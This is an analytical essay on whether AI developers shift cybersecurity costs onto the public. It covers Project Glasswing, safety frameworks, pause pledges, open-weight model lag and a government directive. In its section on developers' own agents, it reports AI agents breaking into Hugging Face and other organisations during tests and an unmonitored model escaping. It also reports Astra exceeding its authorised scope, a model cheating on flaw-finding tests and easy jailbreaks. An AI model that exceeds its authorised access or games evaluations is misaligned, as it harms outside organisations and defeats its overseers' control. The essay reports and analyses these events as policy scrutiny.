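Whether the spending ever ends depends on how many flaws there are. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, described two possibilities in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On the optimistic view, there is a "huge but finite pool" of flaws, and defenders can eventually fix them all. On the pessimistic view, each new model will find kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. Every release would then make the previous scan out of date, and the model's developer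 could sell another. This second possibility would be a much better business for developers, who have some influence over how quickly scans go out of date through how often they release models.

Breunig's rule applies less to simpler precautions. A utility that disconnects a pump controller from the internet, or switches off a service it never uses, doesn't have to outspend attackers to protect either one from remote attack.

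Developers can also hold a model back, which loses them sales. Anthropic did this with Mythos. A company interested only in selling protection could have released the model to everyone and sold scans to frightened customers. Holding Mythos back also made it famous, as Stenberg noticed, but Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned from selling the model generally, at least for a time.

### Dependence on the seller

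How much a defender comes to rely on a developer depends on what the developer provides. A patch keeps working even if the developer doubles its prices or goes bankrupt, but monitoring by an AI model stops when the contract ends. Glasswing's scans mostly produce lasting repairs. Google's security platform includes continuous monitoring, and Pichai told investors that the number of AI workloads it scans and protects had grown by more than 45 per cent in one quarter.

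OpenAI tells applicants to its partner programme that applying doesn't guarantee a place, use of a model, or a timetable. A security firm that builds its product around one of these models depends on OpenAI continuing to allow access, and so does a hospital that buys the product.

Politics can also interrupt the supply. The American government tried to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to change its Pentagon contract to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By April a judge had blocked the designation while the case continued.

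Competition makes this less worrying. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes Daybreak as a direct challenge to Mythos, and Pichai says Google's new security model performs about as well as far bigger ones. If smaller models that anyone can download also do much of the work, as the security company Aisle reported, a defender who loses access to one model can switch to another.

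But competition among sellers does not address the risk created by the information they hold. The journalist Kelsey Piper observed that Anthropic had acquired powerful ways to attack "almost every software project you've heard of". Maintainers who have not yet fixed the flaws in their software depend on the company to keep those flaws secret, whether or not they use its products. Platformer adds that the model's weights became a more attractive target for theft.

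### Influence over rules

Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior officials on Mythos before launching Glasswing, including officials at CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that works with companies to test new models. According to Kampmark, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several large banks on launch day to warn them about the cyber risks. JPMorganChase was already a Glasswing partner, and other banks were obvious future customers, so senior officials were delivering Anthropic's warning to potential buyers, an advantage few companies have.

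The officials may have thought that the warning was true, and AISI's tests suggest that they had good reason to take it seriously. Most critics would also want a developer to tell a government about a dangerous model before launch. Anthropic's influence had clear limits, since the same government was trying to label the company a risk. When Anthropic offered to help evaluate Mythos, it was unclear whether officials would accept.

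There is better evidence of policy that suits the developers well. Trump's June order has agencies promote AI tools for defence but doesn't require developers to submit their models for testing. The order's contents don't show that developers influenced it, since the administration already disliked regulation. Finding out would require meeting records, drafts of the order and lobbying reports.

Developers also have an incentive not to exaggerate the dangers of their products, because a company that says its product could do severe harm gives lawmakers a reason to restrict it and lawyers something to quote in court. Oil companies, for example, didn't publicise climate change to promote their business. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore strongest where a developer expects customers to respond to the warning and regulators to ignore it. Platformer described the American environment in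 April as "barely regulated at all".

### What the commercial motive pays for

The simplest reply to the critics is that some of this help is free. Besides credits and donations, Anthropic offers a free scanner for open-source projects, and Google has given away patches. Anthropic also promised to share what it learned from Glasswing with the whole industry. It has partly kept that promise through its public dashboard, which provides some of the critics' best evidence. But credits also serve as free samples, giving engineers time to build their work around Mythos before they have to pay for it. Both the company and the defender may benefit.

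A stronger reply is that profit can pay for defences that charity would never cover. Google bought Wiz for $29.5 billion as a commercial investment, but that doesn't make a company any less safe when Wiz's software stops a break-in. Stamos called Glasswing "really necessary", partly because he expected open-weight models to catch up at finding bugs within about six months. He is now chief product officer at a security firm, so he isn't disinterested, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is right.

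Commercial sellers also have a reason to make protection work, since customers can leave if it doesn't. This incentive is fairly weak in security, because a customer that nobody attacked can't easily tell whether its protection was good or it was just lucky.

The alarm about Mythos did not benefit every company that sells security. After the model's existence leaked, shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and five other security firms fell 5 to 11 per cent, Nolan reports, because investors feared that AI would replace their products. The AI developers may gain partly at the expense of older firms, two of which became their launch partners a few weeks later.

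The profit motive does the least to protect organisations that can't pay for security products. Pichai's list of customers includes a children's hospital in Texas, but most are companies with large budgets.

### Disclosure and independent review

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, begins his column on Mythos by telling readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic. A developer that recommends a defence could do something similar and state which of its recommendations it sells. It could also publish:

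- how much it earns from security customers
- what its credits cost it to provide, as well as their list price
- what participants pay after the credits run out
- how many organisations asked for access and how many it refused, by sector

Most of this would take almost no effort and embarrass nobody acting in good faith. It would let readers discount a claim by a sensible amount, but finding out whether the claim was true would take independent tests.

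AISI's work on Mythos is a good model for testing claims about danger because AISI tried competing companies' models on the same tasks. Its weakness is that it needs the developer's cooperation. Anthropic gave AISI access to Mythos, including the newer version, but a company with more to hide could decline. A legal right to test models before release would fix that. AISI also plans to add defenders who watch for the attack and respond to it, which would help show how much basic security measures reduce the danger.

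The remedies need testing as much as the threat does, and a fairly simple experiment could test them. Researchers could divide 300 small utilities at random into three groups. The first would get credits for AI scans, the second the same value in an engineer's time, and the third help with basic measures such as those in Cyber Essentials. A year later, professional testers who don't know which help each utility received would try to break into all 300. The developers could pay for this, as long as a body like AISI ran it and published the results whatever they were.

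## Do developers take less care when society is asked to adapt?

A company can earn money from hardening and still guard its own models as carefully as before, so that income does not show whether developers have become less careful. The evidence is the rules they set for themselves and what they did in 2026, when some of their models broke into other organisations' computers.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a framework that lists the capabilities that would require a model to have stronger safeguards and describes those safeguards. The frameworks are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. A developer that relied on outside defences would probably show it in its framework, where it explains why its precautions are sufficient.

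### What the frameworks allow

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) all allow competitors' behaviour to affect each company's precautions. Only DeepMind's framework also treats outside defences as a reason for less protection.

| Framework | Effect of other developers' behaviour | Effect of outside defences |
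|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | A release counts as adding little risk if equally capable public models have few safeguards | A reason against stronger security for the weights, for cyber-attacks and manipulation |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | The company may lower safeguards after a rival's less protected release, on three conditions | No direct effect on safeguards, but some effect on which dangers the company tracks |
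| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | The company commits to delays only in certain competitive situations | None |

DeepMind's clause concerns theft of the weights. It recommends security levels based on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, in which higher levels should stop better-equipped thieves. For a model that could greatly help with severe cyber-attacks, it recommends level 2 plus extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. DeepMind accepts that state hackers might want such a model, but argues that higher security would hamper innovation and is "likely not warranted", given the potential for "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" after a theft. It makes a similar argument about models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

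Shah and colleagues stopped short of arguing that stronger public defences would let a developer do less, but DeepMind's framework comes very close to that argument. The company avoids the cost of better security, and if a foreign intelligence service steals the model, hospitals and utilities have to do much of the adapting. DeepMind doesn't estimate the cost of either the security or the adaptation. It also relies on the *potential* for adaptation, without requiring anyone to show that it is happening. Maintainers have been slow to patch the flaws that AI models find, so expecting rapid adaptation to a stolen model seems optimistic.

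The clause is still weak evidence of carelessness. DeepMind recommends the same level of security for models that could help with biological weapons, although it considers defences against some of those weapons difficult to build. It reasons that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new level, "2+", as a heightened standard. So DeepMind raised its recommended security in the same version that gives outside defences as a reason not to raise it further.

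DeepMind's list of what it may weigh before releasing a model doesn't include outside defences, but two items on it, the likely consequences of misuse and the severity of past incidents, could bring them in indirectly. Both would look smaller if utilities were better defended, and DeepMind could accept weaker safeguards without mentioning utilities as a reason.

The clauses about competitors are more explicit. DeepMind writes that if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This can be true of every company at once. If five developers release equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that attackers could use the other four, even though the five together created all of the danger.

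OpenAI limits this reasoning more tightly. If it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Better public defences might make it easier to argue that the overall risk was no higher, but they would not allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards without a rival's release.

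OpenAI otherwise treats hardening as an addition to its safeguards. When a model reaches the "High" level for cyber-attacks, OpenAI's framework requires tighter security and safeguards against misuse, and the company is also expected to contribute to better cyberdefence. OpenAI came closest to handing a danger over to society with persuasion, which it removed from the framework in 2025. It argued that many of the challenges need "solutions at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI still bans the use of its products for political manipulation.

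Anthropic has no clause that lets it weaken safeguards on the grounds that the outside world is better prepared. The closest is a promise about models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons. For these models, Anthropic says it will give policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to such threats, in addition to its own protections.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

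In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise in its 2023 safety policy to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

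Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a second reason, which is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive measures or even a pause.

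Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who pushed for the change, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people would be upset. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. He also accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the post objected that the old text read as an unconditional promise and that making it conditional was a massive change.

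The current policy commits Anthropic to delaying its most capable models in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither commitment applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for. The company says this has not yet happened. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but it has not promised to do so.

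This change did weaken Anthropic's commitment, but it had little to do with hardening. Anthropic explained it by pointing to what other developers might do, and did not mention patches or hospitals. A critic could argue that Anthropic gave up a promise about its own conduct and then, six weeks later, offered to help with everyone else's defences through Project Glasswing. The timing does not show that one caused the other, and Anthropic withheld its strongest model from the public when it launched Glasswing.

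### Break-ins by the developers' own agents

The usual argument for hardening is that it protects people from users who misuse a model. But in several incidents in 2026, agents reached external organisations while a developer was testing or training them, with no user misusing them.

In the most serious publicly known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped.

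Anthropic then said it had found evidence of similar break-ins by its own models, which had entered the systems of three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in July. Anthropic found these cases itself, but the earliest evaluations were about three months old by then. In September one of OpenAI's agents reached a public chatbot service during a training task, according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026).

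After a break-in, an organisation has to find out what the intruder touched and close the way in, whoever the intruder was. Hugging Face faced that work before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. OpenAI has since introduced closer monitoring, which uses about 20 per cent more computing and is now compulsory for its most capable training runs. OpenAI pays for this monitoring, which should reduce the risk of another incident but does not compensate Hugging Face for the work of responding to this one.

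In Calabresi's terms, OpenAI was almost certainly the cheapest cost avoider. It chose the model, the test and the level of monitoring, and Hugging Face had no part in those choices. Stronger defences might still have kept the agents out, so hardening has some value against developers' accidents as well as against criminals. But the public would then be paying to protect itself from a company's experiments, which is harder to justify than paying for protection from attackers whom no company controls.

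The incident doesn't show moral hazard, however. Cost, haste and misplaced confidence that the tests were isolated are all more likely explanations for the missing monitoring than trust in Hugging Face's security. The August letter calling for stronger defences came six weeks after the attack, so it can't have caused the lapse.

In February, safety experts had already claimed that OpenAI was misapplying its rules by skipping safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cyber-attacks. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The experts' reading seems better, because OpenAI's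 framework mentions long periods of independent work when it describes the risk but doesn't make them a condition in the matching list of required safeguards. A rule is weaker evidence of care when the company that wrote it also decides what it means.

### Pauses and held-back models

The developers also took precautions in 2026 that cost them time and sales:

- **April.** Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which went beyond what its current policy calls for, since none of the policy's thresholds concerns cyber-attacks.
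- **Early August.** OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the top level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release.
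- **Mid-August.** OpenAI said that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.
- **September.** In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, the first of its models to reach it. Later that month it paused training of its most capable models, and the press reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
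- **Autumn.** Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. It said that it had decided this independently of any security incident.

A company that had left safety to the public would have little reason to do any of this. OpenAI says its pause set it back against competitors, though that is the company's own account. The clearest case is probably GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company held back a product that was close to sale. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

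OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. While it was still unsure whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new requirements. It could argue that those requirements were the safeguards the framework calls for, but it was again judging its own compliance.

The interruption to releases was also short. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after news broke that it had shelved the earlier version. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never be released, but neither company has announced a general stop.

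Most of these decisions followed problems inside the company or a rise in a model's abilities. None of the announcements made the next release conditional on hospitals or utilities finishing their patching. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August, the day after the open letter appeared. The letter could not have improved anyone's defences overnight, so we can't infer OpenAI's motive from the timing, but the company did not wait for the urgent repairs it had just asked for.

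Early access for defenders involves joint care, so restricting Mythos and hardening against it supported each other. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, the patches that Glasswing's members were preparing would have been less useful.

### What developers ask of lawmakers

Developers have asked for rules as well as public help, so Public Citizen's complaint that the industry fights regulation does not fit every company equally well. Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. It also recommends that national rules match as closely as possible, to avoid a race to the bottom.

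Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in late 2026 that developers agree on common standards, including limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model crossed a set level. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman left open how to enforce this and what role governments might play. They also suggested basing the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published.

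Common rules would help careful developers by removing their disadvantage against careless rivals. That makes developers' support for such rules believable, but it also means they give up little by supporting them until a government passes one. Rules about safeguards would not settle who pays when the safeguards fail. None of the three frameworks commits its company to compensating outsiders, so a developer could follow its own policy exactly and still leave a hospital to pay for all the damage from an attack.

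### Replacement or addition?

No developer in this record relaxed its safeguards and cited better public defences as the reason, so the record has no direct evidence of moral hazard. Anthropic relaxed a commitment but cited its competitors. DeepMind cited outside defences as a reason for not recommending more security, but it raised its recommended level in the same update.

Hardening has mostly been added to developers' safeguards rather than replacing them. DeepMind's 2025 plan includes societal readiness in a safety case alongside the company's own controls, and OpenAI's framework asks for contributions to cyberdefence on top of its required protections. The exception is weight security, where DeepMind cites society's expected adaptation as a reason not to go further. This limited replacement may be the right decision if the drawbacks of stronger security would outweigh its benefits, but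 DeepMind has not published figures showing that they would.

More safeguards in 2026 do not prove that developers took more care, because the models also became more dangerous and the safeguards may not have kept pace. The invented developer dropped its safeguards, but a developer could also take less care by never adding the next one. Outsiders would see only that its precautions had grown more slowly than they might have.

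Safety cases could reveal this. DeepMind requires one before it publicly releases a model that has reached a critical level, but its framework doesn't commit it to publishing the safety case. DeepMind aims to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A model that DeepMind considered safe because utilities would adapt might not meet that description, so the utilities might never learn that DeepMind was counting on them.

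## Would these defences be needed whatever any one developer did?

A water utility would have to protect its pump controllers even if DeepMind stopped training models tomorrow, because attackers could use someone else's. Many developers and security experts give some version of this reply to the charge of shifting risk. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Other developers will soon build models with the same abilities.
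2. Some of them will publish the weights, which nobody can then recall.
3. Hostile governments will build such models for themselves.
4. The flaws are already in the software, so anyone who looks hard enough can find them.
5. Society therefore has to strengthen its defences even if one developer stops.

Bernardi and colleagues argued for adaptation on similar grounds, since they think restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Some of these claims have good evidence, but others have little.

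### How quickly others catch up

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, quickly matched Mythos Preview. Its GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month, April 2026, and became the second model to complete one of AISI's long attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By June, a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). So if Anthropic had never trained Mythos, a model of roughly the same ability would probably have existed within weeks, assuming OpenAI would have worked just as fast without that competition.

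OpenAI and Anthropic still control who uses these models, so the public's exposure depends heavily on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI measured the lag by finding the older closed model that performed about as well as each new open one. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, a February model, on 70 short tasks. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack that AISI also gave Mythos, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study, was about five months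 behind on the short tasks. But it did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model seven months older, so its lag there was longer than AISI's headline range.

Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January, but this was for general ability across many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a longer lag for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on cyber tasks alone. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the same model around four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

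| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | September 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 was an early test of that. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, releasing them a little under five months after Mythos Preview. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. Anthropic's post on these tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber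 capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concluded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" without meaningful safeguards. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its claim needs checking against tests by people with less to gain. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. In a separate test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 drew on remembered code in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code of a well-known project can notice a planted change without understanding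 why it is dangerous. Some scores for finding vulnerabilities may therefore overstate GLM-5.3's ability, and may do the same for closed models, in which Irregular saw the same behaviour.

Still, attackers don't need the best model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that within about nine days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help them. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper than Opus 4.6, at $6.12 against $15.17 for each task that both models solved every time. Those figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI notes that real costs may vary.

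Nobody can recall published weights, but someone has to decide to publish them. Z.ai waited two weeks while it tested the model and gave it to selected security partners, which shows that an open-weight developer can also choose to delay release. Baptista and Chen report that the company defends open release by arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers need strong tools too. Readers may disagree with that argument, but Z.ai chose to release the model, and describing the spread of these models as inevitable hides who makes such decisions.

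The claim about hostile governments has the least public evidence, and it matters less than it seems to. Some people doubt that China can match American developers without the most advanced chips, a point Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, made to Axios. But a government that can't build a model like GLM-5.3 can download it. A government with its own expert hackers also probably gains less from the model's help than a small criminal gang does.

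### Flaws that were already there

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It had fixed roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. One of the bugs was 20 years old. As with curl, the flaws already existed, but it is harder to know whether other people could have found them without the model.

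In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company Aisle, reports that the company gave small, cheap open-weight models the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, and that the models recovered "much of the same analysis". He concluded that the advantage in AI cybersecurity lies in the system that experts build around a model, not in the model.

But Aisle gave its models a lot of help. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, a critique on a discussion forum, points out that the models received the relevant pieces of code, with context and hints. Mythos had to find those pieces itself, in programs that can run to millions of lines. A commenter in another discussion, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, noted that Aisle's models recognised the flaw in all 18 tests with a flaw, but also reported one in 12 of the 18 tests without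 one.

A scanner with that error rate would be close to useless. If one piece of code in 1,000 had a flaw, the scanner would find it but also raise about 666 false alarms (two-thirds of the other 999), and a maintainer would have to read them all. Eighteen tests are too few to give a reliable rate, and a full system would filter the results before anyone saw them. But filtering is the difficult part, so the replication supports only the fairly narrow claim that cheap models can often recognise a flaw once someone has shown them where to look.

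Aisle has a commercial interest in its conclusion. It sells the kind of system that Fort says matters more than the model, and an invitation to try its product appears on the same page as his report. But the company has a record of real discoveries, which is stronger evidence than the replication. The Decoder notes that, by Aisle's own account, the company has reported 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and five in curl. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort bases his later claims on public security advisories, which anyone can check.

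If a skilled company could already find serious flaws with ordinary models, defenders needed to act before Mythos appeared, which supports the reply. The same finding would also mean that Mythos mattered mainly because it could do more of the work without experts, which helps people who have none. Fewer attackers could have built a system like Aisle's than could download a model that doesn't need one.

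### What a lead of four to seven months allows

Suppose a developer gives a new model to defenders four to seven months before an open-weight model with the same abilities appears. The security vendor Tuskira estimates that fixes take three to five months to get from a private report to users' machines. A flaw that defenders report on the first day may therefore be fixed anywhere from four months before attackers get the open model to one month after.

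Defenders can't report every flaw on the first day, though. If they find flaws at a steady rate over a four-month lead, and each takes three months to repair, only those reported in the first month will be fixed in time, a quarter of the total.

| Lead | Time for a fix | A flaw reported on the first day | Share of all flaws fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | Fixed 1 month early | 25% |
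| 4 months | 5 months | Fixed 1 month late | None |
| 7 months | 3 months | Fixed 4 months early | 57% |
| 7 months | 5 months | Fixed 2 months early | 29% |

The calculation favours defenders in some ways, because it assumes that every flaw gets a patch and that everyone installs it, including a utility with a controller too old to update. By early November, almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, projects had patched only 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. In other ways the calculation favours attackers, since they need time to turn a new model into attacks, and sensible defenders fix the worst flaws first. The programmer who writes as jyn argued in September that the extra time Glasswing had given defenders was running out and that the remaining hard part was installing the fixes.

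Small delays can matter a lot when the lead is only slightly longer than the repair time. If the developer of the open model waited another two weeks, as Z.ai did, a four-month lead would become four and a half. With three-month repairs, the share of flaws fixed in time would rise from 25 to 33 per cent. With five-month repairs, even a flaw reported on the first day would still not be fixed in time.

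Once attackers have a capable model, security fixes help them, because a published patch shows where the flaw was and they can use it against people who have not yet updated. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches without help from people. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish that code. So a patch can temporarily increase the danger to those who install it late, especially operators that need weeks to test every update.

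Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this kind of lead an adaptation buffer. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Helen Toner* defines it as the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that making good use of these buffers is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all.

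The comparison with nuclear weapons explains some of her doubts about preventing the spread. An article from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points out that controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was possible partly because bombs need enriched uranium. Copying an available AI model requires no comparable material, although training a new one still requires a great many advanced chips.

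Toner accepts much of the argument from inevitability, but her idea of a buffer still leaves developers with a lot to do. The leading developer knows before anyone else what its model can do, so it decides how early defenders find out. A developer that publishes weights decides when the buffer ends. Whether utilities can use the time depends on whether they have staff and money. A utility that spends six months of a seven-month buffer applying for a grant has little time left to improve its defences.

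### If I don't, someone else will

Even if every hospital needs a stronger network whatever any one developer does, that does not mean hospitals should pay for it. Suppose five factories discharge waste into a river, and the waste from any one of them is enough to make a town downstream need a water-treatment plant. Each owner can truthfully say that the town would need the plant even if his factory discharged nothing. If that excused him from paying, it would excuse all five, and the town would pay for the whole plant although it polluted nothing.

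The AI case is messier because some developers are in other countries and part of the need for defences comes from badly made software. That is a good reason to charge a developer for only a share of the cost, but not to charge it nothing.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one person's bowl of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim that he hurt no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argues that when a harm comes in degrees, a person who adds an amount too small to notice is still responsible for that fraction of it.

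His answer fits developers who each add a little to the danger. It fits less well when one developer's restraint would prevent nothing because a replacement would do the same thing. If a chemist turns down a job at a weapons laboratory, the laboratory may hire someone else the next day. But the excuse works only if the replacement exists, arrives just as soon and does just as much harm, and people often claim this without checking.

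Toner gave an example of such an unchecked claim in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Companies that want to sell advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates say that China will sell them if America doesn't. When the interviewer objected that China can't make the chips, Toner agreed and called the claim "totally disconnected from the reality".

The excuse is better founded for Mythos, because GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month. Anthropic could fairly say that holding back alone would have made little difference to the best closed models. But GPT-5.5 was also closed, and the comparable open model took almost five months to arrive. If both companies had waited, attackers might have had to wait too, so neither company can use the other as an excuse for what they did together.

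The leaders may also affect how fast the others follow through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said it had built safeguards against distillation into Fable 5, a model it launched in June, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. It would have little reason to do so unless it thought rivals learned from its models this way.

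Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test, but was still far behind American models at building attacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap, which would make sense because a model that learns from other models' answers learns little about tasks they refuse to do. If so, strong refusals and limited access would slow rivals as well as criminals, and how soon attackers get a capability would depend partly on how carefully the leading developers guard it.

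Bringing that date forward adds to the danger, but a careful developer that reaches a capability first can also reduce it by sharing the capability with defenders. This can give them time they would not have had if a careless developer had got there first. Anthropic can reasonably claim to have done this in April, since Mozilla had fixed hundreds of bugs months before GLM-5.3 existed.

### The June 2026 export directive

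On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the American government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

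Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had identified a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, according to the longer version of Anthropic's statement in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials had given it only verbal evidence, so it may not have known everything that worried them.

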